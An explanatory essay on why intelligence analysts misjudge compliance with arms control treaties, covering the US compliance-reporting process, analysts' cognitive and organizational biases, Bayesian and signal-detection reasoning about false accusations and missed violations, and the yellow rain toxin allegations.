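# Why intelligence analysts misjudge compliance with arms control agreements, and what this implies for agreements on AI

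## What a compliance judgment is and how it goes wrong

Arms control agreements are agreements between states to limit, reduce or ban certain weapons or military activities. Some are legally binding, as treaties are, and others are political promises. A state that breaks one usually tries to hide it, so the other parties need a way to find out. They use inspections where the agreement allows them, and for the rest they depend on intelligence such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages, seismic readings and informants' accounts. Treaties use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems that a state operates itself. A compliance judgment is a conclusion, drawn from all this material, about whether a state is meeting an obligation under an agreement.

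Governments have accused states that were complying with agreements and have missed real weapons programs. Agreements to limit artificial intelligence would require similar judgments. No record of compliance with such an agreement exists yet, so most of the evidence about likely errors has to come from experience with older weapons.

### One suspicious building

Suppose countries A and B belong to a treaty that bans the production of nerve agents, except in small amounts for testing protective equipment. Nerve agents are chemically close to some common insecticides, and similar equipment can make either. A's satellites photograph a new building beside a pesticide factory in B. It has few windows, a double fence and a tall ventilation stack, and trucks come at night. Months later, a man who claims to have driven one of the trucks tells A's intelligence service that the workers wear gas masks.

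A's officials first have to settle what they have observed. The photograph is genuine, but "ventilation stack" is an interpretation, and the object may be part of a cooling system. The driver may have lied about the gas masks in the hope of getting a visa. The officials can also miss evidence against B. If the satellites pass at predictable hours, B can keep the most revealing deliveries under a roof until the satellites have gone.

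The analyst must then infer what activity a site is used for. A nerve agent plant would need fences, ventilation and masks, but so would a plant that handles toxic pesticide ingredients in an area where theft is common. An analyst who relies on the resemblance to a weapons plant may conclude that the site is one. Another, who has known the site for years as a pesticide factory, may assume that a new building there is also for pesticides and never reconsider.

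Even if A were certain about the chemistry, it would still have to decide whether the treaty forbids the activity. B might be making a few kilograms of nerve agent, for example, under a treaty that allows "small amounts" and gives no number. A's lawyers might assume a limit that the negotiators never agreed to, or read the phrase so loosely that a stockpile counts as research. The legal question can decide a case even when nobody disputes the facts. The U.S. State Department's annual compliance report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), gives an example. In 2024 the United States was withholding from Russia the data updates, notifications and missile telemetry provided for in New START, the treaty that then limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The department classes this as a lawful countermeasure to earlier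 Russian violations and finds the United States in compliance with all its obligations. An observer who knew only what the United States had done would need a legal argument to reach that finding or to contest it.

Whether B acted deliberately is a separate question. The president of B may have ordered the production, or a factory director may have exceeded a permitted quantity and told nobody in the capital. Under the U.S. State Department's general definition, any action or omission contrary to a state's obligations is a violation, whether deliberate or not. But the response should depend heavily on intent, since a factory director's error calls for a complaint and a secret presidential order calls for something stronger. In the invented treaty, intent also affects the legal question, because the exception for protective equipment depends on what B wants the agent for.

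Doubt accumulates with each step. If A's officials are 90 percent sure of what they saw, 90 percent sure of what the activity was given what they saw, and 90 percent sure of how the law applies to that activity, they can be only about 73 percent sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even before they consider intent.

Last, A must decide whether to accuse B in public. An accusation may expose the driver, and A will find it hard to withdraw. Silence may let the production continue. The United States has changed how it handles this decision in the case of Chinese nuclear testing. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" but, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, did not find that China had violated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.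 On February 6, 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno alleged outright that China had set off a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, and had disguised it. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that his colleague Christopher Yeaw cited a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 and saw "very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion." China denies breaking its testing moratorium. According to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026), the head of the organization that monitors the test ban responded that his staff had identified no event that day with the profile of a nuclear test.

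The announcement came more than five years after the alleged test. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted that the April 2025 compliance report did not mention such testing in China, and that nobody outside the government knew when officials had reached their conclusion. Officials may have been responding to new evidence, a new policy, or both. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, found the seismic evidence inconclusive but still advised Germany to take the possibility of a violation seriously. A's officials are in roughly the same position with the building.

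### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, different people handle these questions. Collectors run the satellites, intercept the messages and recruit the informants. Analysts at the CIA and the other intelligence agencies work out what the material shows about the activity. On the most important questions, the agencies produce a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment in which any agency can record its dissent. Lawyers and policy officials at the State Department, rather than collectors or analysts, normally decide whether a state has violated a treaty, and they give their findings in the annual compliance report.

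The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the report by April 15 each year. The Secretary of State prepares it after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and needs the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence. Before a 1998 amendment, the intelligence director was only consulted. The April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, was still the most recent in February 2026. In it, the U.S. State Department says that it contributes policy advice and legal expertise, while the intelligence agencies provide the underlying factual evidence. DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the department had merged the bureau leading this work with the nonproliferation bureau in July 2025, partly because the two were "often at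 odds with each other."

Congress has sometimes required the intelligence director to report on compliance directly, rather than through the State Department. A 2015 provision of the U.S. Code requires the director to send Congress a separate assessment of other countries' compliance by June 15 whenever the April report is late. A 2017 law required the director to notify Congress within 15 days of determining that a Russian weapon was inconsistent with the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In both cases, an intelligence official has to compare a country's conduct with the text of a treaty, which is usually left to lawyers.

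The report's vocabulary matters for anyone who wants to count errors. The U.S. State Department uses "violation" only when it has made a determination about a legally binding agreement. It uses "compliance concern" when it has reason for suspicion but some factual or legal uncertainty remains, and "adherence" when discussing political promises. Some findings appear only in secret annexes, so public silence about a country does not prove that the U.S. government has no suspicions. Concerns can also stay in the report for years. The 2025 edition concludes that the evidence does not support a finding that Burma violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but it lists a continuing concern about Burma's past nuclear work, with details dating back to the 2011 and 2012 reports. The department added nothing new in the analysis section. The law requires each significant question to stay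 in the report until it is resolved, which keeps old questions from being dropped but also lets a suspicion remain without new evidence.

Critics with quite different politics have found the State Department's annual compliance report unsatisfying. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted firmer analysis. In 2020, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the department cast blame while offering little evidence. Both complaints arise partly because the department publishes its conclusions but keeps much of the evidence secret.

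A compliance judgment can be wrong in two ways. A false accusation is a judgment that a state is violating an agreement when it is not, as when A declares a violation and the building makes insecticide. A missed violation is a failure to recognize a real one, as when the building makes nerve agent for weapons and A does not realize it. The term also covers covert programs that nobody suspected. A government that declares only a "compliance concern" makes neither error, which protects it from being proved wrong but makes its accuracy hard to measure. Officials may also depart from what their analysts conclude. If analysts write that nerve agent production is possible, officials announce it as fact, and the plant makes insecticide, the government has made a false accusation even though the intelligence was sound. If analysts recognize a weapons plant and officials choose to say nothing, the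 analysts have missed nothing, but to outsiders the case looks like a missed violation.

### Errors that begin in the mind

Robert Jervis and Richards Heuer did most to bring psychology into the study of such mistakes. Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers fit new information to their existing beliefs and tend to see another state's conduct as more centralized and planned than it is. The second tendency could lead analysts to assume that B's factory director acted on orders. Heuer, a CIA officer, made a similar case about analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), drawing on experiments in cognitive psychology. Both men thought many failures could be explained without incompetence or dishonesty. Capable people working from incomplete evidence see what they expect to see, and their expectations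 are usually reasonable.

Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence so that it favors what one already believes. An analyst convinced that B cheats interprets the night deliveries as concealment and never asks whether B's ordinary pesticide plants also get deliveries at night.

Jack Davis, a CIA analyst, manager and teacher for half a century, illustrated this bias with the 1973 Arab-Israeli war in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. CIA analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilizing, but believed that neither country's leader would start a war he was bound to lose and that Egypt needed years to rebuild its air force. They therefore read the mobilization as exercises or defense. Their supervisor recalled a decade later that they had agreed not to panic until they saw one particular sign, but when it came they decided to wait for another,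 and then for a third, and by then the war had begun. The story rests on one man's memory, and Davis conceded that anecdotes cannot replace surveys or controlled experiments.

He also drew from such cases what he called the paradox of expertise. Specialists have more invested in their picture of how a country normally behaves, so they may be slower than newcomers to accept that something abnormal is happening. On this view, the analyst who has followed B's pesticide industry for twenty years is the most likely to overlook its nerve agent. This doesn't mean A should give the file to a novice. Davis stressed that the expert's picture is right most of the time, and that analysts could hardly produce assessments without one.

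Mirror imaging means assuming that foreign decision-makers reason and act as one's own would. A's analyst thinks that his own government would never put a double fence around an insecticide store, and concludes that B must be hiding a weapon. The same habit can make him miss a violation if he reasons that no sensible government would risk its foreign trade for a few tons of nerve agent. According to Davis, veteran analysts resent being accused of mirror imaging, and with some justice, since many have spent years studying the leaders in question. He thought the problem arises when analysts reach the limits of their knowledge about a foreign leader and fill in what would make sense to someone with their own training.

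A worst-case assumption treats the most dangerous reading of ambiguous evidence as the true one. For example, A's analyst reports that B has 500 tons of nerve agent because the storage hall has room for that much. Military planners sometimes assume the worst case as a precaution, which is reasonable. The assumption becomes an error of judgment when a minister is given the figure as an estimate of what B has. Unlike confirmation bias and mirror imaging, which can skew a judgment either way, worst-case assumptions skew it almost entirely toward false accusations.

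Davis doubted that warnings help much. He repeated a comparison with optical illusions, which persist after someone points them out. He had more faith in structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit.

### Errors that begin in the organization

Analysis is also what Davis calls a "mental and social process," and some failures would occur even if every analyst reasoned well alone. One such failure is groupthink, in which members of a cohesive group that values agreement suppress their doubts. For example, a chemist on A's team thinks the ventilation is too weak for nerve agent, but she says nothing because her colleagues reached their conclusion weeks ago.

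Politicization means bending analysis toward a policy preference, whether under open pressure or because analysts anticipate what their superiors want. For example, after A's foreign minister has called B a cheat on television, a branch chief might delete the word "possibly" from the draft before anyone asks him to. Davis separated such motivated distortions, which come from ideology, worldview or political preference, from cognitive biases, which distort how analysts handle information without any such motive. The two can be very hard to tell apart in a finished assessment, because an analyst who sincerely overrates the evidence and one who wants to please the minister may write the same sentence.

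Stovepiping means passing information up one channel without review by others who could test it. The agency that recruited the truck driver sends his story straight to the minister's office, so it never reaches the chemists who would have noticed that he describes the wrong solvent.

Overcorrection is reacting to one kind of error in a way that raises the risk of the opposite kind. Suppose an inquiry finds that the building made insecticide. Two years later, A's analysts, wary of repeating their mistake, too readily clear a second building that does make nerve agent.

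### The kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot rerun history with better analysts to learn how often these errors occur and what reduces them, so the evidence has to come from several partial sources. Probability theory gives the rates of false accusations and missed violations that follow from stated assumptions, such as how common cheating is and how strong the evidence must be before a government declares a violation, but the assumptions themselves have to come from elsewhere.

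Case histories and official inquiries give the closest view of analysts' actual work, since investigators have often read the secret files and questioned the people involved. But inquiries tend to follow conspicuous failures, and a missed violation enters the record only if something later exposes it. Their writers also know the outcome, and Davis warned that hindsight bias leads critics to overestimate how well they would have done and underestimate how ambiguous the evidence looked at the time.

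Scored records compare many past judgments with what happened, so they aren't limited to famous failures, though accuracy on general political questions may not carry over to treaties. Surveys add what analysts report about their own work. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single bias or remedy, usually on short, artificial tasks without the pressures of working in a ministry. Studies of how states might verify an AI agreement can describe what an inspector or satellite might detect at a data center and what innocent activity might look the same, but they have no past judgments to score.

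## What probability theory predicts about false accusations and missed violations

Whether A should believe that B's new building makes nerve agent depends partly on the photograph and the driver's story, and partly on how often suspicious buildings of this kind turn out to be weapons plants. Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability for combining the evidence with this frequency.

### How far an alarm should change a belief

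The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 5 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 19, because there are 19 cases without a violation for every case with one. The base rate is how common violations are among the cases examined, and it sets the odds before any evidence about the particular case comes in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the state is violating than if it is not. The rule is then:

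odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 5 percent of suspicious buildings are weapons plants, and that A's photo analysts raise an alarm over 80 percent of the weapons plants and 10 percent of the innocent buildings. Among 1,000 suspicious buildings, the 50 weapons plants produce 40 alarms and the 950 innocent buildings produce 95, so only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are correct. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. An alarm is 8 times as likely for a weapons plant as for an innocent building (80 ÷ 10), so it raises the odds that the building is a weapons plant from 1:19 to 8:19, which is again about 30 percent. A minister who hears that the analysts detect 80 percent of weapons plants could easily assume that a building they flag is 80 percent likely to be one.

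Even excellent tests can produce more false alarms than correct detections when the thing they look for is rare. The psychologist Gary McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, imagined a company in which 2 percent of employees use drugs. Its test detects 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. An employee who tests positive has only a 28 percent chance of being a user.

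The base rate is often the least reliable number in the calculation. If A's analysts think that 20 percent of such buildings are weapons plants, the same alarm raises their estimate to 67 percent. Two analysts can therefore agree completely about a photograph and still disagree about B without either being biased. Analysts should include their expectations about B in the odds they set before considering the evidence. Analysts with confirmation bias count those expectations a second time when they give weight to evidence such as the night deliveries, which have a likelihood ratio of 1 if innocent plants receive them just as often.

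### When a second source adds nothing

Now suppose the driver's report is as reliable as the photo analysts' alarm, with the same rates of 80 and 10 percent, and independent of it. The odds rise by another factor of 8, to 64 to 19, and the probability reaches 77 percent. If the driver had only heard about the photograph and repeated what it showed, his report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability would stay at 30 percent. An official who sees two reports can't tell these situations apart without knowing where each report came from.

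Two sources can make the same mistake even if they have never communicated. Toxic pesticide ingredients would explain both the tall stack and the gas masks, so an innocent plant that misleads the photo analysts is more likely than most to mislead the driver too. If the driver raises a false alarm in 40 percent of the cases where the analysts have already raised one, rather than 10 percent, his report only doubles the odds of a violation (80 ÷ 40). The probability then rises to 46 percent instead of 77 percent.

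### When inspectors find nothing

Suppose that B admits inspectors after the photo analysts' alarm but before the driver comes forward, and the inspectors find nothing. Inspectors find nothing in 60 percent of cases with a hidden program and in 98 percent of cases without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.61 (60 ÷ 98), so the clean inspection should cut the odds of a violation by about 40 percent, which lowers the probability from 30 percent to about 20 percent. The drop is modest because these inspectors miss most hidden programs.

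A clean result is almost no evidence that B is hiding a violation, although an analyst may argue that it proves how well B hides things. Such a result is 98 percent likely if there is nothing to find and 100 percent likely if B conceals a violation perfectly, so its likelihood ratio in favor of a violation can never exceed 1.02 (100 ÷ 98).

A clean inspection makes a hidden program less likely, but it also makes any program that does exist more likely to be a well-hidden one, which is why the analyst's argument is tempting. Suppose half of all hidden programs are well hidden, and inspectors find nothing at 95 percent of those and at 25 percent of the badly hidden ones. The average is still 60 percent. After the clean inspection, the probability of a well-hidden program rises slightly, from about 15 to 16 percent, but the probability of a badly hidden one falls from about 15 to 4 percent,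 so the total probability of a program falls from about 30 to 20 percent.

Concealment is evidence of a violation when somebody observes it and violators do it more often than compliant states. Suppose B's guards hold the inspectors at the gate for two days while trucks leave by the back. If half of violators would do this and a fifth of compliant states would, the likelihood ratio is 2.5, which would have raised the probability of a violation from 30 percent to 51 percent. The ratio is closer to 1 if compliant states also have reasons to keep inspectors out, such as trade secrets, unrelated military secrets or a wish to keep a neighbor uncertain. Analysts who overlook such reasons can make serious mistakes, as they did over Iraq's apparent concealment in 2002.

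### Where to set the threshold

Bayes' rule gives a probability, but A still has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it declares a violation. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed from work on spotting aircraft on radar, describes the consequences of that choice.

Suppose A's analysts score every suspicious building on how much it looks like a weapons plant. The scores of innocent buildings form a bell curve, and the scores of weapons plants form another of the same width, centered 1.5 standard deviations higher (the standard deviation measures a bell curve's width). The curves overlap because some innocent buildings score higher than some weapons plants. A declares a violation whenever a building's score passes A's threshold. The table shows the results of different thresholds for 950 innocent buildings and 50 weapons plants. Its last row shows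 the effect of better evidence, which moves the curves further apart.

| Distance between the curves | Threshold | False accusations | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 deviations | Half a deviation above midway | 11% (100 of 950) | 40% (20 of 50) |
| 1.5 deviations | Midway | 23% (215 of 950) | 23% (11 of 50) |
| 1.5 deviations | Half a deviation below midway | 40% (381 of 950) | 11% (5 of 50) |
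| 2.5 deviations | Midway | 11% (100 of 950) | 11% (5 of 50) |

Lowering the threshold from midway catches six more weapons plants and accuses 166 more innocent buildings. As long as the curves stay where they are, A can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, it needs evidence that better separates weapons plants from innocent buildings, such as a soil sample that distinguishes nerve agent residue from pesticide residue.

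For this reason McClelland wants intelligence agencies to measure accuracy by the distance between the curves, which researchers can calculate from the rates of hits and false alarms. An agency that only lowered its threshold would catch more violations but would be no better at telling them from innocent activity. In many experiments, people moved their thresholds when the consequences of the two errors changed, and he suspects that well-publicized failures move intelligence agencies' thresholds too.

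He also rejects the percentage of correct judgments as a measure. An analyst who cleared every building in the table would be right 95 percent of the time but would never find a weapons plant. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that worried colleagues brought him, and supposedly said he was wrong only twice.

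### What the two errors cost

The right threshold depends on how much each error costs. Let p be the probability that B is violating, M the cost of ignoring a real violation, and F the cost of acting against a compliant state. Each cost measures how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one would have been. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is therefore better when

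p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed violation is four times as bad as a false accusation, A should act when the probability of a violation is above 20 percent, so a single alarm, which puts it at 30 percent, is enough. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and A needs the driver's independent report as well. If a false accusation is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent, and even the two sources together fall just short. The harm from each error also depends on which action A is considering. A needless request for an inspection does little harm, so A can reasonably make one on weak evidence that would never justify bombing the plant.

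A low base rate worsens the tradeoff between these errors. A score at the midpoint, where the two curves cross, is equally likely from either kind of building, so the probability that the building is a weapons plant stays at the base rate of 5 percent. Declaring a violation at 5 percent makes sense only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false accusation. If the two errors are equally bad, A should set the threshold so high that it would miss almost nine in ten weapons plants.

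False alarms can also cause later misses. In a footnote, Betts cites David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff in 1973. The Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely in May than in October. Elazar was wrong in May, and he complained that afterwards he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. He therefore failed to sway his colleagues in October, when he was right. If A wrongly accuses B, A's allies may not listen the next time, and F should include that loss.

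None of this justifies exaggerating p. A minister who believes there is a 30 percent chance of nerve agent, and demands an inspection because the danger is so great, may be acting rationally. An analyst who believes the same but reports 63 percent because the danger is so great has made a mistake, even if the minister makes the same demand. The analyst reached 63 percent by multiplying the odds by four, on the grounds that a missed violation is four times as bad as a false accusation. The minister, who weighs the two errors the same way, then applies the 20 percent line to the inflated figure. Together they have counted the harm of a miss twice, and they will act whenever the true probability exceeds about 6 percent, barely above the base rate. The inflated figure will also mislead any official who uses it for another purpose, such as deciding whether to bomb.

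*A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004), a Financial Times commentary, suggested that something similar happened before the Iraq war, when analysts under constant pressure never to miss a disaster emphasized the worst outcomes and policymakers then emphasized them again. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) recommend that analysts state separately how likely each possibility is and how much it would matter, and only then weigh the two together.

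They also point out that a common way of grading analysts rewards overstatement. Suppose an analyst's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, and she thinks a ruler has a 60 percent chance of surviving the year. Her expected score is 0.52 if she honestly reports 60 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.6 if she claims to be certain that he will survive.

### Are some failures inevitable?

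Betts argued that no reform can prevent all strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow a failure weaken over time. He called many sources of error "unresolvable paradoxes and dilemmas rather than curable pathologies." The overlapping curves illustrate part of his argument, since every threshold produces errors as long as the curves overlap. Worst-case analysis, which he considered a mixed blessing as a remedy, amounts to lowering the threshold.

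Other remedies involve different trade-offs. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, a later book reviewed by the Federation of American Scientists (2007), Betts recalled that overseers demanded tighter limits on circulating secrets after the exposure of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. After September 11, he noted, the main recommendation was wider sharing. According to the CIA's review of the book, he also objected to centers that bring together analysts from several agencies, because they can reduce competition between analyses and create new barriers to sharing information.

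Betts also blamed the major failures more on leaders' psychology than on analysts who overlooked data. Better evidence helps little if a minister dismisses it, and signal detection theory covers that problem only if one treats the minister as part of the detector.

The main reply is that failures can become rarer even if they never stop. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compared successful attacks with ones the authorities prevented. According to START, a research consortium on terrorism, he found that prevention depended more on precise, tactical intelligence and on leaders willing to act on it than on imagination or better analysis. A review from Air University Press notes that he even disputes the usual account of Pearl Harbor, in which the Americans had enough intelligence but misunderstood it. Dahl's remedy amounts to collecting evidence that moves the curves further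 apart. His cases are attacks, though, and a covert weapons program may have no date or target for an informant to reveal. Inspections and samples are probably the nearest equivalent to that kind of intelligence.

The arithmetic gives some reason to disagree with Betts and Dahl, who both expect little from better analysis. An analyst who discovers that the driver was only repeating the photo analysts' conclusion lowers A's estimate from 77 percent to 30 percent without collecting anything new about the building. In *The Limits of Prediction*, a CIA analyst writing as Bobby W. (2019) takes a middle position, arguing that no commission can remove the limits on forecasting but that research shows individuals and teams can improve their judgments.

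### Why the true rates remain unknown

The percentages for A and B are hypothetical, and probability theory cannot supply real ones. A government's record can also overstate its detection rate. If A detects 40 of 50 weapons plants and only five of the ten it missed ever come to light, its record will show a detection rate of 89 percent instead of 80. The findings in the State Department's annual compliance report cannot provide the base rate of violations either, because they are the judgments whose accuracy is in question.

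The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) identifies two further obstacles. Secrecy limits how far agencies can examine their own performance, and their predictions can change what happens. If A correctly accuses B, and B empties the building before inspectors arrive, the accusation may be recorded as false.

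## Yellow rain and Sverdlovsk, two accusations compared

Outsiders do occasionally learn enough to check an old accusation. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of two breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons and toxins. The first charge was that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were spraying villages with a poison made by molds, and most of the evidence for it has since been discredited. The second was that a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk had leaked anthrax, which turned out to be true. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of the ban on biological weapons, doubted both charges.

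### How the toxin charge began

The Hmong are a highland people of Laos and neighboring countries. From 1960 the CIA secretly recruited many of them to fight the Laotian communists, and some kept fighting after the communists won in 1975. Refugees who reached Thailand described aircraft dropping poison, most often a yellow one that fell like rain. In its first telegram on the subject, in September 1978, the American embassy warned Washington to treat the stories as "raw information rather than confirmed fact" (Meselson and Robinson, *The Yellow Rain Affair*, 2008). Cambodian soldiers fighting the Vietnamese made similar claims. By the end of 1981, the alleged death toll had reached at least 6,500 in Laos and 981 in Cambodia (Tucker, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, 2001).

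The symptoms that refugees described, including heavy bleeding, matched no known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in Army medical intelligence, suggested trichothecenes, a family of poisons that certain molds produce on grain. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported finding them in a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Watson and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish an unconfirmed result. But a senior State Department official discussed "securing the maximum impact from this issue" in a declassified memorandum cited in *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987). On September 13, 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare.

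That evidence was the one Cambodian sample. The soldiers who fell ill in the area had seen no aircraft spraying or chemical shells. An American doctor who examined patients from these incidents blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue.

In a special National Intelligence Estimate in February 1982, the intelligence agencies conceded that they lacked "proof in the scientific sense" of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing." Tucker explains that they thought pieces of evidence too weak on their own formed a coherent whole. But the pieces were not independent. Refugees and soldiers supplied most of the stories and samples, and the symptoms in the stories had led Watson to look for trichothecenes.

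### Testimony, medical reports and defectors

American officials interviewed 60 Hmong refugees in 1979. An Army medical team conducted the larger set of interviews, for which Hmong interpreters selected only people who said they had witnessed attacks. The team's questionnaire began by asking about the refugee's health "prior to this incident," which presupposed that an incident had occurred. Tucker adds that many refugees hoped their cooperation would help them gain asylum in the West.

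Haig told Congress in March 1982 that victims described a common set of symptoms. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, Meselson's wife, went through the records of 217 interviews, 193 of them with Hmong. Only 8 percent of those interviewed reported bloody vomiting, and 21 percent reported rashes or blisters. Five people described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report.

The government began to check the stories properly in November 1983, when the State and Defense Departments sent a joint team to Thailand. The team reinterviewed a man who had claimed to have seen attacks on a village "with his own eyes." When asked how he could have seen them while fighting in a distant jungle, he said others had told him about them. Three families from neighboring houses could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. Haig's report had claimed that secret intelligence showed military activity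 at the time and place of every reported lethal attack, but that match is weak evidence if interviewers had pressed the refugees for exact dates they didn't know.

The team also looked for people whom earlier interviewers had ignored. One was a resistance leader who had spent eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly occurred. He said he had never experienced a chemical attack or seen any evidence of one. Between December 1983 and June 1984 the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them. Its doctors attributed symptoms to causes such as explosions, smoke and heat. Army medical intelligence replied that the attacks had largely stopped by the time the team arrived. That might explain the lack of new victims, but not the resistance leader's testimony, because he had lived on Phu Bia since 1975.

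Defectors gave conflicting accounts. Tucker reports that some from the Laotian government and the Vietnamese army described Soviet advisers handling chemical weapons at a Vietnamese port. Haig's report relied on a Laotian pilot who had fired smoke rockets at Hmong targets and "surmised" that the smoke was poisonous. More than a year earlier, an American Air Force pilot had questioned the same man and concluded that the rockets very probably contained no chemical agent and might have been full of small metal darts. Nobody ever recovered a chemical shell or rocket. A retired CIA officer later wrote that he and his colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers, including some from battles in which chemical weapons had supposedly been used, and had heard of nothing like yellow rain.

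### What the laboratories found

The two laboratories that reported trichothecenes were at American universities. Government laboratories in four countries found none. The table gives the counts from Robinson and colleagues and from Meselson and Robinson.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine, plus some plants and powders | Nearly 40% of blood and urine samples, and 5 others |
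| Rutgers University | 1 yellow powder, from ABC News | Found |
| U.S. Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental, 20 of blood and urine | None |
| Swedish defense laboratory | About 50 | None |
| French defense laboratory | Number not given | None |

Minnesota's highest reading was 143 parts per million of the toxin T-2, in a yellow powder collected in Laos. The Army and Porton Down tested portions of the same powder with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any T-2.

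Defenders of the charge argued that the toxins had decayed before the government laboratories ran their tests. Tucker cites a Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes on leaves disappear in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that pure T-2 is stable and that nobody has shown it would decay in the stored samples. The powder also sat for seven months before it reached Minnesota, so rapid decay would make the Minnesota result hard to explain.

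Contamination is a more likely explanation. In the previous four years, the Minnesota chemists had published more than twenty papers on work with much larger amounts of trichothecenes, including T-2. Traces left on glassware could produce a false positive. Laboratories check for this by testing controls, which are comparable samples from people or places with no connection to an attack. The chemists said their controls were clean but never adequately reported how many they had tested, or in what order.

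In April 1987 an analyst in Army medical intelligence compiled Minnesota's results for 146 people whom the records listed as controls. The laboratory had reported toxins in 24 of them, or 16 percent. If these figures are right, alleged victims were only about 2.4 times as likely as controls to test positive. Even that difference may have had nothing to do with attacks, because most refugees gave blood and urine weeks after their alleged exposure, when a real victim would probably have tested negative. Army experiments on monkeys showed that blood tests for T-2 poisoning would be useful for only about six hours.

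Some positive results may also have come from moldy food. Canadian investigators found trichothecenes in the blood of 5 of 270 people in Thailand who had reported no attack. Watson objected that these people ate refrigerated food, on which the molds could grow, and so were a poor comparison for villagers without electricity.

### The yellow spots

For three years, American investigators collected samples of yellow rain without identifying their main ingredient. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put one under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples from Laos and Cambodia, and all were mostly pollen.

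Watson proposed that the Soviets had added the pollen deliberately. On this account, yellow rain was a "very clever mixture" because pollen dust would carry the toxin into the lungs once the spray dried. If so, drops from a single batch should contain much the same pollen. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf, and that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, concluded that the spots were bee droppings when Meselson and a colleague described them to him by telephone.

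Entomologists did not yet know whether Asian honeybees defecate in swarms. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched it happen near Chiang Mai. Bees flying almost too high to see produced a shower that lasted several minutes and left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The State and Defense team observed other showers the next month, including one that fell on the team's doctor. Hmong who claimed to have witnessed attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison. In 1976 some Chinese villagers had also mistaken yellow showers for poison sprayed from aircraft, but Western investigators did not learn of the Chinese study of those showers until 1983.

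### The case that remains for the charge

The bees account for the yellow spots, but a chemical attack need not leave any, so Tucker regards the matter as unresolved. A United Nations expert group, which Laos and Vietnam kept away from the alleged sites, reported in 1982 that it could neither prove the allegations nor disregard the circumstantial evidence. Critics of the bee explanation asked why swarms would defecate only on rebel villages. Bruno Schiefer, a veterinary pathologist who specialized in these toxins, doubted that so many reports of illness in people, animals and plants could all be imaginary. Tucker suggests that the Vietnamese may have used an unidentified incapacitating agent instead, and cites a 1969 Pentagon memorandum about four incidents in which communist forces seemed to use such a chemical on American troops. In 2007 Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalyzed declassified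 evidence and concluded that it favored the use of chemical or biological weapons, though not conclusively.

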